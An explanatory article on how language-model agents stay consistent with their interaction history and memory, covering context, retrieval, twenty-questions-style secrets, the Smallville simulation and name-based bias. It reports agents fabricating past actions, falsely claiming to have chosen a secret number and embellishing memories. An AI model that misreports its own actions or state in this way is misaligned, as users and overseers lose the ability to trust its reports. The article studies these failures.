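# Consistency of language-model agents with their own interaction history and memory

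## What an agent's history is and how it reaches the model

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software gives the model some text, for example a customer's message or the contents of a web page. The model produces more text, and the software carries out part of it as an action, such as sending an email, running a program or passing a reply to the user. The software then gives the model the result, and the loop starts again. Companies use these agents to write code and deal with customers, and researchers use them to play people in simulations.

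An agent that runs for days builds up a history of instructions, promises, spending and conversations. It is consistent with this history when what it says and does now fits what happened. Agents can fail at this in ways that look like human forgetting or lying, but the causes are different because an agent's history reaches its model only as text.

### A model keeps nothing between calls

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where each w is a token (a word or a piece of one). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one of them, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating these steps to produce a whole reply.

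The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. All users share these weights, and conversations don't change them, so developers have to supply the history themselves. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface through which programs call the Claude models, tells developers to send the full conversation with every request. DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* gives the same instruction. OpenAI can store the conversation on its own servers instead, but it still bills all the earlier input as input each time, because the model has to process it again.

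While a model generates text, the machine stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the tokens and the weights fully determine the contents of this cache, so it holds no additional information. Chance enters only through the tokens the model outputs. If a model "decides" on something by chance and never writes it as a token, the decision leaves no trace in the machine.

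### From event to action

Suppose an agent books travel for a small firm. On Monday Ruth, an employee, tells it she can't fly before ten because she drives her son to school. On Friday she asks it for a ticket to Lisbon. Monday's message can affect Friday's booking only if it isn't lost at any of several steps in between.

An agent's history, *H*, is everything that has happened to it. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) write a run as a sequence (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ), where each *a* is an action and each *o* is an observation. The software uses *H* to write the agent's record, called its memory, *m*. The memory contains stored messages, observations and actions, plus any summaries and notes. A note is an entry that the agent writes for its own later use, such as "Ruth: no flights before 10".

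In the simplest agents, *m* is a transcript. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, contrasts this plain storage with two more ambitious methods. In "reflection", the system reviews a finished run and stores a critique or correction. In "experience", it condenses many similar runs into general rules. Both methods can make the record more useful, but they also make it depend more on the model's own interpretation of events.

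On Friday the software reads from *m* to build the context, *c*. This has to fit in the context window, the limited text that a model can refer to while it produces its next output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window of its larger models holds a million tokens, and accuracy and recall degrade as the text grows, an effect known as context rot. Both the size limit and context rot are reasons to leave things out. One way is compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version, usually a summary. Another is to keep a memory store, text that stays outside the window until the agent needs it. Retrieval selects items from the store and puts them into the context. Many systems convert each item into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and fetch the items closest to the current request, and some also favour recent or important items.

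Finally the model samples an action, *a*. The whole path looks like this:

- *m* = write(*H*)
- *c* = read(*m*, *o*)
- *a* ~ p(*a* | *c*)

Here *o* is the latest observation (Ruth's request for a ticket), *c* also includes that request and the agent's standing instructions, and ~ means "drawn at random from". Luo and colleagues use nearly the same formula. *H* does not appear in the last line, so if two different pasts produce the same *c*, any given action has the same probability after either one. For example, an agent that has lost its note about Ruth's mornings is in the same position as one that Ruth never told about them.

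Each action, including any mistake, then becomes part of *H*. If the agent books a seven o'clock flight and logs "booked Ruth's preferred early flight", later contexts may contain that line, and the model cannot independently detect the error.

The terms for agent memory come from psychology, by way of older AI programs. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) takes its division into working memory and long-term memory from systems such as Soar, which predates language models by decades. Anthropic likewise calls the context window a kind of working memory. The comparison is useful but limited, because the context window holds only what someone or something has put there, while a person can hold a number in mind without saying it.

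### Where behaviour and history come apart

Ruth may end up with a seven o'clock flight because of a fault in writing. The summary of Monday's messages might keep "Ruth is going to Lisbon" and drop the rule about mornings. Or the fault may lie in reading: the note is in the store, but Friday's request mentions a city and a price and nothing about mornings, so retrieval ranks the note too low to fetch. (Reading can also bring in too much, as when the rule about Ruth's mornings turns up in a colleague's booking.)

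The third place is acting, where the model can produce an action that conflicts with correct text in its context. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* by asking up to 250 questions per game about an object's physical properties, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. In one version, they told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what the object was at every step and gave it the correct rankings by weight, length and so on. It contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games, compared with 173 without any of that help. Current models presumably do better, but the result shows that having the facts in the context isn't enough by itself to prevent contradictions.

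The fourth source of trouble is the weights. A model has to produce something even when *c* contains nothing relevant, and it then relies on associations between words or facts that it learned in training. If Ruth has never mentioned seats, the agent may still write that it has booked "your usual aisle seat", because business travellers in its training text tend to like aisle seats. Huang and colleagues saw a simple case of this when they told models to think of a number from one to ten and then asked whether it was one, or two, and so on. The "yes" answers clustered on seven, which people also tend to pick. One version of GPT-4o said yes to seven in about 60% of trials and to no other number in more than 20%.

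Ruth sees the same seven o'clock flight whichever of these went wrong. To fix the agent, someone has to check whether the rule about mornings was in *m*, and then whether it was in *c*.

### The game of twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a person asking a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and the chatbot replying that it has. A human player would now have a particular object in mind, such as a guitar, but the chatbot has only its reply, which doesn't specify an object.

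Suppose the first few answers establish that the object is a stringed musical instrument that is not played with a bow. A guitar, a banjo and a concert harp all fit. The person then asks whether it normally stands on the floor. A player who had already chosen an object would have to say yes for the harp and no for the guitar. For the chatbot, nothing in *c* separates these cases. It has a single distribution, perhaps 70% on "no" and 30% on "yes", and the software draws from it. Drawing "no" rules out the harp. Shanahan and colleagues describe the objects that still fit as existing in "superposition", and each answer makes the set smaller. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the demonstration into a classroom exercise and compares it to a "surprise version" of the game described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which no one picks the object beforehand and it emerges from the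 questions.

The person can easily check whether the chatbot had fixed on an object at the start. Suppose the person gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot says a guitar. Many chat programs let the user regenerate the last reply, which means the software samples again from the same context. This time the chatbot may say a banjo, which fits the earlier answers just as well. If it had fixed on a guitar at the start, every regeneration would name a guitar.

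Writing the object down solves the problem. Shanahan and colleagues note that the agent could record its choice in a monologue that the user doesn't see, or in coded form in the visible dialogue. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was told to choose secretly among ten numbered options. The model's later answers were spread across the ten. When the context contained a sentence stating that the secret choice was number 8, the model put about 99.9% of the probability on number 8.

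Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into a theorem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. If an agent sees only the public conversation, *c*, and two secrets both fit the conversation so far, then the rules require different answers for the two secrets to some question. The agent's reply comes from one distribution, p(*a* | *c*), which is the same whichever secret was chosen, so the reply can't be right for both. Unless the conversation reveals the secret, such an agent cannot guarantee answers faithful to a secret chosen at the start.

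A model might still settle on the same object every time it reads the same opening words, so that the words and the weights together fix the choice without anyone writing it down. The number game gives some evidence on whether this happens. If a model has a number in mind, the shares of "yes" across all ten questions must add up to one, even if the number differs from run to run. Huang and colleagues ran each question 200 times on 17 models. For 11 of them the total was below 0.05, which means they answered no nearly every time. The version of GPT-4o that favored seven had a total of 1.085, about what a real choice would produce. However, its total rose to 2.18 when the range had only three numbers and fell to 0.08 when it had twenty, so it was probably judging each question on its own.

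An agent with no secret doesn't have to contradict itself, though. Kocakir and Ugurdag show this for Bulls and Cows, a game in which a host picks a five-digit number and scores guesses at it. A host could instead start with no number and, at every turn, pick at random one of the numbers that still fit its earlier answers and score the guess against that. Its games have exactly the same distribution as an honest host's, so the player could never tell the difference. In simulations, both kinds lasted 5.92 guesses on average. But this host has to work through all its earlier answers again at every turn, and real models are bad at that. In November 2026 the researchers played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode. It claimed to have picked a number every time and contradicted itself in every game, first doing so between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game its answers left 73685 as the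 only possible number, but when they guessed it, ChatGPT said that two digits were in the right place. Five games on one account is a small sample, but it suggests that Shanahan and colleagues were too generous when they described the chatbot's answers as consistent with everything before.

Baldelli and colleagues tested this more systematically by copying a conversation after four turns and continuing each copy differently. In one copy they asked the agent to reveal its secret, and in the others they asked whether the secret was a specific candidate. An agent passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and no other. On Hangman, plain models passed between 2% and 12% of the time. Four memory systems built for retrieval did about as badly, at 0% to 14%, because they store what the two sides said and neither had stated the secret. When the software made the model rewrite a private notepad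 at every turn, the pass rate rose to between 76% and 100%. On a harder task, playing a patient with a hidden illness, pass rates with the same notepad ranged from 18% to 96% depending on the model.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a choice made there exists as text. That text remains available to the model only as long as the software keeps it in the context, and providers differ in what they keep. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* illustrates a conversation in which messages carry over from step to step but reasoning does not, although developers can choose to keep it on some models. Under the rules in DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, reasoning from an earlier turn is dropped unless the model used a tool in that turn. Anthropic's newer models keep earlier reasoning by default, while its older ones lose it. Even on the newest models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved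 thinking*, a developer who edits earlier messages may have to let the system drop the affected reasoning. An agent selling an item could therefore decide in its reasoning to accept no less than €80, open by asking for €100, and have no record of the €80 limit by the next turn.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

A *contradiction* is a statement that cannot be true together with the record or with something the agent said earlier. For example, the agent contradicts itself if it tells Ruth on Tuesday that her flight leaves from Terminal 1 and on Wednesday that it leaves from Terminal 2, with no new information in between.

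An *omission* is a failure to act on something in the history that is relevant to the current case. The flight at seven is an omission whether the rule about mornings never reached the context or was in the context and had no effect.

A *fabrication* is a statement about a past event that never took place, such as an agent's report that it phoned the airline when it made no call. A chatbot also fabricates if it claims to have thought of an object when no object exists anywhere in the system. Kocakir and Ugurdag likewise describe ChatGPT's claim to have picked a number as a false statement about its own state, even if an unintentional one.

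A *broken commitment* is a mismatch between what the agent promised to do and what it then did. For example, it promises to ask Ruth before spending more than €300, then buys a €450 ticket without asking. The cause is often an omission, where the promise has dropped out of the context, but the person who was promised has relied on it either way.

Some departures from the past are reasonable. Upreti and colleagues propose that a system which asserts something at one time should go on asserting it "unless new information changes the state". If Ruth writes on Thursday that the school holidays have started, a flight at seven becomes a sensible booking, and an agent that still refused to consider it would be ignoring its record. A test for inconsistency therefore has to check what the agent learned between the two moments. Sampling again from the same distribution gives the agent no new information,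 so the switch from guitar to banjo is not a change of mind.

An agent can also faithfully follow a false record. Anthropic tells developers that the earlier assistant messages in a request don't have to come from Claude and that developers can write them. A developer could insert a message in which the agent promises Ruth a refund, and the model would have good reason to honour it, since in *c* it looks like any other promise. If it did, the agent's behaviour would agree with *m* but not with *H*. A test that compared the agent with its stored record would miss the error, because finding it requires knowing what really happened.

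## Misremembering in Smallville, a simulated town

In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Google built Smallville, a simulated town whose 25 agents had to keep track of two days of neighbours, conversations and appointments (Park, Morris and colleagues, *Generative Agents*, 2023). The town resembles the video game The Sims, with a café, a bar, a college and a pharmacy. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT, produced everything the residents said and did. The lead author, Joon Sung Park, hoped that such agents could help predict how people in an online forum would respond to, for example, a measure against disinformation (Stanford HAI, *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, 2023). Agents can only be used this way if they act on what has happened to them.

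Each resident began as one paragraph of text. John Lin's paragraph, for example, gives his job at the pharmacy, his wife and son, and what he thinks of his neighbours. The software split the paragraph at the semicolons and stored each phrase as a memory. It then repeatedly gave the model a description of what the resident could see, prompted it for what the resident would do, and moved a figure on the map to match. A statement such as "Klaus eats lunch" means that the model wrote a sentence saying so and the figure went to the café.

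### The memory stream

Two days in Smallville produced more text than gpt-3.5-turbo could process at once, and summarising all of it made the agents' answers bland. When someone asked Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, what she was passionate about, she talked about collaborating on events and keeping the café clean. Park and colleagues therefore kept everything in a long list, called the memory stream, and had the software select items from it for each situation. Given selected memories instead of the summary, Isabella talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

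Each item in the stream has a description, the time of its creation and the time when the agent last retrieved it. The software scores every item like this:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

*Recency* is 0.995ʰ, where *h* is the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory. *Importance* is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory enters the stream. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as a 10. The model gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. *Relevance* is how close the memory is in meaning to a query, the question or situation the agent faces. The software represents the memory and the query as lists of numbers and measures their cosine similarity, which is how closely the two lists point in the same direction.

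Next, the software rescales each of the three quantities so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In Smallville, all three weights α were 1. The software adds the highest-scoring memories to the context until it is full.

The rescaling makes recency matter far more than you would expect from the figure 0.995. A memory that hasn't been retrieved for 48 hours still has a raw recency of 0.79. But if it is the least recently retrieved memory in the stream, rescaling lowers its score to 0, while the most recently retrieved one gets 1. Each retrieval also resets a memory's recency, which makes the agent more likely to retrieve it again, while the recency of memories that aren't retrieved keeps falling.

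Programmers have since reused the scheme in Mesa-LLM, a library for building simulations. Its *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* has the same rescaling and weighted sum.

### Reflection and planning

Klaus Mueller is a sociology student in Smallville. When he had access only to his observations, he said that if he could spend an hour with one person he knew, he would choose Wolfgang, his dorm neighbour. Klaus met Wolfgang more often than anyone else, but only in passing.

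Reflection is meant to fix this problem. When the importance scores of an agent's latest events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software shows the model the agent's 100 most recent records and asks for three questions those records could answer. The software then retrieves memories for each question and asks the model for five insights, with the numbers of the records that support them. One such insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. Insights go into the stream as new memories, and later reflections can build on them. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria Lopez, who also works hard on research. Because retrieval treats an insight like any other memory, a wrong insight can later serve as evidence for another.

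Planning deals with a different problem. If the software gives the model Klaus's description and the time and asks what he should do now, the model might have him eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30, and again at one o'clock. Each answer is reasonable for a student at that time of day, but eating three lunches in an hour is absurd.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives lunch a 60% probability at each of the three times, whatever Klaus did before. If the software always picks the most likely action, he eats three lunches every day. If it samples actions according to their probabilities, he eats exactly one lunch on only 29% of days (3 × 0.6 × 0.4²), three on 22% and none on 6%. A better model of what students do at 12:30 wouldn't help much, because the model would still make each choice independently of the others.

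Every morning, the software prompts the model to outline the agent's whole day in five to eight parts, then breaks the parts into hour-long blocks and those into pieces of five to fifteen minutes. The plan goes into the memory stream, where the agent can retrieve it. With a plan, Klaus has lunch at the café at noon, works in the library at one and walks in the park at three. This is the same remedy as writing down the secret object in twenty questions. At every step, the model also judges whether the agent should react to something it has just seen. If so, the software regenerates the plan from that moment on.

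### Interviewing the residents

After two game days, Park and colleagues asked the agents 25 questions, five each on their self-knowledge, memories, plans, reactions to surprises ("Your breakfast is burning!") and reflections. For each agent, they collected answers under five conditions. One used the full architecture, and three cut off access to some or all of the memory stream. In the fifth, a human crowdworker watched a replay of the agent's life, inspected its memories and answered in character.

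A hundred evaluators, who could also see the replay and the memories, ranked the five answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live uses to rank players.

| Condition | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
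| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents with no memory. Under TrueSkill's default settings, the three-point gap between the full architecture and the version without reflections means that the full architecture would win about 69% of the time. With the gap of almost nine points between top and bottom, the top would win about 93% of the time. Park and colleagues describe that gap as eight standard deviations, which makes it sound larger than it is. TrueSkill's standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating, so it shrinks as more evaluators vote, however similar the answers are.

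The study probably understates the effect of planning, because all the agents had lived through the two days with the full architecture and only lost access to parts of their memory for the interview. An agent that had never planned would have acted differently over those days, for example by eating lunch more often. The crowdworkers were also a weak baseline. The first author had to replace four of the 25 sets of human answers because they weren't coherent or weren't in the agent's voice.

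Most importantly for consistency, the evaluators ranked answers by *believability*. A fluent answer with an invented detail can seem more believable than a vague but accurate one, even to evaluators who could check it against the agent's memories.

### What the residents got wrong

Rajiv Patel, a painter, had heard that Sam Moore was running for mayor. When an interviewer asked him about the election, he answered, "I haven't been following the election too closely." The information was in his memory stream, but he failed to retrieve it. His answer alone would not reveal the error, since many people don't follow local elections.

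When asked about Isabella's party, Tom Moreno said, "I'm actually not sure if there is a Valentine's Day party." But he did remember that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella "at the party, if one is happening". He had retrieved his memory of the plan but not of the conversation in which he heard about the party.

The scoring formula can easily produce this result. In one possible case, again with invented numbers, Tom last retrieved the invitation 30 hours ago and his plan two hours ago, while thinking about the election. Their raw recency scores are 0.860 and 0.990, and the lowest in his stream is 0.818, for a memory not retrieved for 40 hours. After rescaling, the invitation gets 0.23 and the plan 0.95. The model rated the invitation 5 for importance and the plan 7, and the ratings in the stream range from 1 to 9. The invitation matches the question best, with a similarity of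 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the plan and 0.60 for the worst match in the stream.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella told Tom about her Valentine's Day party | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Tom will discuss the election with Isabella at the party | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 2.50 |

If a dozen recent memories about Sam and the election score between 1.73 and 2.50, they may fill the rest of the context. Tom's answer would then be quite sensible, because the context would mention something he will do at a party but include nothing confirming that there is one.

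Changing the weights is a clumsy fix, because relevance would have to count almost five times as much as each of the other two factors before the invitation ranked above the plan. The underlying problem is that the formula scores each memory separately, while the plan makes sense only together with the invitation. The software could store a pointer from the plan to the invitation and fetch both. It already stores pointers like this for reflections.

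Isabella correctly said that Sam was running, but she added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", which Sam had never told her. She had attached a small fabrication to a true memory. Park and colleagues found that such embellishments were more typical than wholly invented events, and that agents who lacked a memory often admitted it. Other embellishments came from the model's training, as when Yuriko credited her neighbour Adam Smith with writing *Wealth of Nations*.

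Two of the paper's sample dialogues also seem to conflict, which the researchers don't discuss. Tom tells Isabella that he dislikes Sam Moore and thinks Sam is out of touch, but John tells a reporter that he, Yuriko and Tom have all agreed to vote for Sam. If both dialogues come from the same run, either Tom changed his mind or John made up the agreement.

### Isabella's new interests

While Isabella was planning the party, other agents kept suggesting ideas, such as a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. These had little to do with her character, but she rarely said no. Later, when someone asked whether she liked English literature, she replied, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!"

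Park and colleagues suspect the cause is instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests and makes it polite and cooperative. The memory system probably made things worse. The software regularly rewrites each agent's description by searching the memory stream for the agent's "core characteristics" and summarising the results. Every suggestion Isabella accepted became a memory, so it could end up in the description, which is included in many of her later prompts. Her original paragraph was also stored as memories in the stream, so it had no special protection.

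It is hard to say whether this counts as inconsistency. People pick up interests from their friends, and Isabella's answer agrees with her record at that point. But she took up almost anything anyone proposed, which makes this case suspicious.

More recent systems keep an agent's original description separate from later changes. In *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 compete for water on a grid. Each has a fixed original profile and an editable copy, and the model sees both whenever it chooses an action. An agent can revise its copy only when it reflects, which happens, as in Smallville, when the importance of new memories passes a threshold. Within 40 steps, one agent revised its profile at Smallville's threshold of 150, two did at a threshold of 80, and five did at a threshold of 40. The average step of the first revision also fell from 35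 to 18.6.

So reflection, which helped Klaus see whom he had most in common with, also gives an agent more occasions to rewrite its own profile. The evidence is thin because Ng and colleagues tested each threshold only once, and between eight and fifteen of the 25 agents died during the runs. They also measured changes in the text of the profiles, and an agent can edit its stated values without acting differently.

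*ID-RAG* describes a system that moves the agent's identity out of its general memory and into a separate store that the agent can search. In simulations of a mayoral election, agents with the separate store recalled their identity better by the fourth time step than agents without it, with every model tested. Such a store should keep many party suggestions from crowding out Isabella's original character, but it wouldn't stop her from agreeing to them.

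### Who came to the party

At the start of the simulation, only Isabella knew about the party, which she planned to hold at the café from five to seven on 14 February. She invited people as she met them. Maria helped her decorate and invited Klaus, because her profile included a crush on him. By the end of the second day, twelve other agents knew about the party. The researchers searched each agent's memory stream and found the conversation in which it had heard the news. Word of Sam's candidacy likewise spread from Sam to seven others.

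Five of the twelve invited agents came. Of the seven who stayed away, three mentioned other commitments. Rajiv, for example, was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested in going but had made no plan to go on the day.

Those four look like cases of omission, and the planning prompt may explain them. When the model plans an agent's day, its prompt contains a description of the agent and a summary of the day before. If the summary leaves out the invitation, the party is unlikely to enter the plan. But an interviewer's question contains the word "party", which makes the invitation highly relevant. An agent can remember the party when asked about it and still forget it when deciding what to do at five o'clock. This is a problem for any test that relies on interviews, because the questions help the agent remember.

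The researchers also asked the agents at the start and end of the simulation whether they knew one another. The share of the 300 possible pairs in which each agent knew of the other rose from 0.167 (about 50 pairs) to 0.74 (222 pairs). Of 453 answers about other agents, six (1.3%) were hallucinated. That rate is low, but "Do you know of Maria Lopez?" is an easy question because it contains the name that retrieval has to match and the agent can answer yes or no. The figure doesn't measure how often an agent added a false detail about someone it did know, as Isabella did with Sam.

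### Longer histories and newer models

Simulating two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars in model fees. Simulations have since become much longer, and *Emergence World* (2026) reports one that ran for 15 days of real time. Context windows have also grown, which raises the question of whether agents still need a memory system or the software could give the model an agent's entire history.

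Goel and Zhu (2025), in *Lifelong-Sotopia*, tested this with pairs of characters who met repeatedly over about 40 episodes. In each episode, both characters had a private goal, such as getting a friend to agree on a film. The models were given either the full text of all earlier episodes or a summary of 200 to 300 words per episode, covering what had happened, which negotiating tactics the characters had used, and what the agent had learned about the other character. GPT-4 scored each episode from 0 to 10 for believability and for how far the agent had achieved its goal.

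With the full text, both scores fell as the episodes went on for all three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024), and GPT-4o did worst. Agents confused their own identity with the other character's and pursued goals from earlier episodes. People who played the same roles kept high scores throughout. With the summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 stayed close to the maximum, and Llama 3.1 declined more slowly.

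The fall in believability is probably less steep than it looks. GPT-4 had scored long conversations too generously, so Goel and Zhu gave it a checklist of eight faults and deducted five points for each one. Two faults, such as repeating a sentence and continuing the conversation after reaching its goal, reduce a perfect score to zero.

The good results with summaries should also be read with care because, as Goel and Zhu point out, an agent could do well in most of the episodes without remembering anything. They wrote five harder episodes that depended on past events. In one, an agent who got tired of driving on an earlier road trip wants a friend to share the driving on a new one. Believability held up in these episodes, but the models' goal scores dropped to between 6.6 and 6.9, while people still did well. GPT-4o scored 6.9 with summaries and 5.9 with no memory, so memory raised its score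 by about one point out of ten.

One human player learned in an early episode that the other character was a graphic designer with a lot of drawings to do. Much later, the player needed to borrow $3,000 from her and offered to help with the drawings in return. She agreed to lend $2,000, when she would usually have offered about $500. The models had the same sort of information in their summaries but mostly failed to use it.

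The summaries seem to have helped mainly by removing distractions. Consistent with this, summaries of 300 words worked better than those of 50 or 1,000, and 1,000 was the worst. *Shachi* (2025) reports a related pattern across four agent designs. The design without memory had the lowest goal score, 8.85, against 9.12 with the full history. But among the three designs with memory, the full history gave the lowest relationship score, 3.79, and a window of only three gave the highest, 4.07. The differences are small, and the designs may differ in other ways.

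*E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, to simulate ten people for 60 days. In the simplest version, the model read the scenario and the entire history so far, then wrote the next day's actions for everyone. A judge found that 73.5% of the actions were near-duplicates of others. The repetition resembled Klaus's three lunches, but the same routine went on for weeks, even though the model could read about every previous day. Telling the model to avoid the errors seen in earlier output lowered the share of near-duplicates to 62.8%, and replacing older history with a summary gave 71.0%.

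Gong and colleagues then built a system that tracks each person's goals, plans and knowledge separately and updates them after every action. It also has the model write several possible outcomes for an action and picks one at random, because the model otherwise tended to choose outcomes in which everything went well. Near-duplicates fell to 22.3%. The researchers ran each method only once, and the same model wrote the actions and judged them, but the gap is large.

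The new system, however, showed no clear advantage in consistency, which the judge scored by whether changes in people's behaviour followed from their experience. The simplest version got 56.5 out of 100 and the new system 52.1. Repetition may well raise the score, because someone who does the same thing every day shows few changes that the judge could mark down. Gong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they continued the simulation for two weeks without letting people form new long-term goals. In the second week, people had no active project 30% of the time, compared with 1% in the full system, yet the consistency score was higher, at 58.5 against 53.6.

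## How a name brings in traits from the training data

Yuriko, an agent in Smallville, described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist and credited him with writing *Wealth of Nations*. Park and colleagues point out that an 18th-century economist of the same name wrote the book.

The biography came from the neighbour's name, because no event in the town could have taught Yuriko that her neighbour wrote the book. The problem with Tom Moreno and the party, by contrast, came from retrieval. Names without a famous bearer can have a similar but smaller effect. They may suggest that a person is a woman or comes from Korea, and they may make other agents slightly more willing to believe what that person says.

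### A name as evidence

For a language model, a name changes which text is likely to follow. One way to think about this is Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds of a claim:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 neighbours is an economist and that, in the model's training text, the name Adam Smith appears 200 times as often for economists as for other people. The name then raises the odds that a neighbour is an economist from 1:999 to 200:999, which is a probability of about 17%. If the context contains nothing else about Adam, the model will make him an economist in about one in six answers.

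The context might also include a line giving Adam's occupation as baker. If such a line appears for 1 in 50 people who aren't economists but only 1 in 100,000 economists, the likelihood ratio is 1/2,000, and the odds that he is an economist fall to about 1 to 10,000. That is ten times lower than before anyone mentioned his name, so the stated occupation outweighs the name.

The ratio of 200 is the questionable number. Most living people named Adam Smith have nothing to do with economics, so for an actual neighbour the ratio should be close to 1. But a model learns how often names and facts occur together in writing, and most texts that mention an Adam Smith are about the economist.

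Bayes' rule also explains "economist" better than it explains the book. A neighbour alive today cannot have published anything in 1776, so a careful reasoner would reject the claim whatever the name. gpt-3.5-turbo still produced the title, which is a very likely continuation of a sentence that already contains "Adam Smith" and "economist".

Associations like this are older than chatbots. *You are grounded!* (2020), a study of how given names affect language models, lists names alongside famous people who had them, such as Adam with Smith, Albert with Einstein and Karl with Marx. (Models also have favourite names for people they invent, and *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found the same made-up experts on unrelated websites.)

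Inferring traits from a name is reasonable when the task is to guess. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) does this to predict a person's nationality. It prompts a model to recall real, famous people with the same or a similar name, along with their nationalities, and uses these as clues. Yuriko's answer was a fabrication because it presented a guess as something she knew about her neighbour.

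### The name swap test

To find out whether a name caused an answer, you can rerun the same scenario with only the name changed. For Yuriko, you would save the context from her interview, replace every "Adam Smith" with a name like "Adam Novak", and compare how often her answers mention economics. You would run both versions several times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. It is also better to try several replacement names, since "Adam Novak" may have its own associations.

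The number of runs needed to detect a difference between names depends on the size of the effect. If one name leads to a certain answer 95% of the time and another 50% of the time, about a dozen runs per name are usually enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 52%, you need nearly 10,000 runs per name.

*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026) applied the test to rooms instead of people. The agents, which ran on models that process images and text, kept notes as they explored and finally had to choose a room. The researchers then repeated the final decision after swapping the names of the chosen room and a room of another type, leaving the objects, doors and image unchanged. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, switched to the other room, which now had the original choice's name, in 33% of runs. When the researchers repeated the prompt without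 changes, these models switched to that room in only 9% of runs. For closed models the figures were 22% and 5%. The effect was significant for seven of the eleven models and absent only for Gemini 4 Argon.

So the baker example overstates how well models weigh evidence. These agents had a record of what was in each room, which should be more informative than a label, but a sizeable minority of their decisions still followed the label.

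### Names in a chatbot's memory

Most users have a name that suggests their sex, and many have one that suggests an ethnic group. ChatGPT's memory feature stores facts about users for later conversations, most often their names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

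The researchers took the first message from real chats and had models answer it again with different names in memory. To compare responses by sex, they used 30 common names, such as Ashley and Anthony. Each had been given to more than 500,000 American babies since 1960, over 98% of them the same sex. To compare responses by race, they used lists of names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans.

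One request was for "5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects in 95% of its replies when the stored name was Anthony, but its replies split almost evenly between the two subjects when the name was Ashley.

A single pair of replies can't establish a bias. Even if both names led to the same even split, a quarter of all pairs would give education to Ashley and engineering to Anthony, and another quarter would do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

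H = P(pair fits a harmful stereotype) − P(pair reverses it)

With identical splits, H is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For the ECE message, H is 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45 if we assume Ashley's split is exactly even and count every mismatched pair as harmful.

In most chats, a name has much less chance to affect the reply. The study sorted chats into 66 tasks in nine domains, such as employment, health and travel. In replies from GPT-4o mini, the average rate of harmful gender stereotypes was a fraction of 1% in every domain. Requests to write a story produced the highest rates, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, did worse than the five newer ones. Based on 100,000 chats, the study also found no significant differences between groups in the accuracy, clarity or general quality of the replies.

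GPT-4o rated the pairs of replies. When the researchers told it which reply had gone to which group, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They solved this by hiding the groups from it. Its ratings for gender then correlated with human ratings at 0.86, but its ratings for comparisons between Hispanic and White names correlated at only 0.34, so the results on race are less reliable. The method also misses differences in what people write about and how they write, because it uses the same message for every name.

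Using the name to guess what "ECE" means is defensible. Most people who train to teach small children are women, so a chatbot that uses the name will be right more often than one that ignores it. But an Ashley who studies engineering will get the wrong projects about half the time, while an Anthony on the same course almost never will. The stored name is correct but doesn't settle what the user is studying, so the chatbot could ask.

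### Presumed cultures

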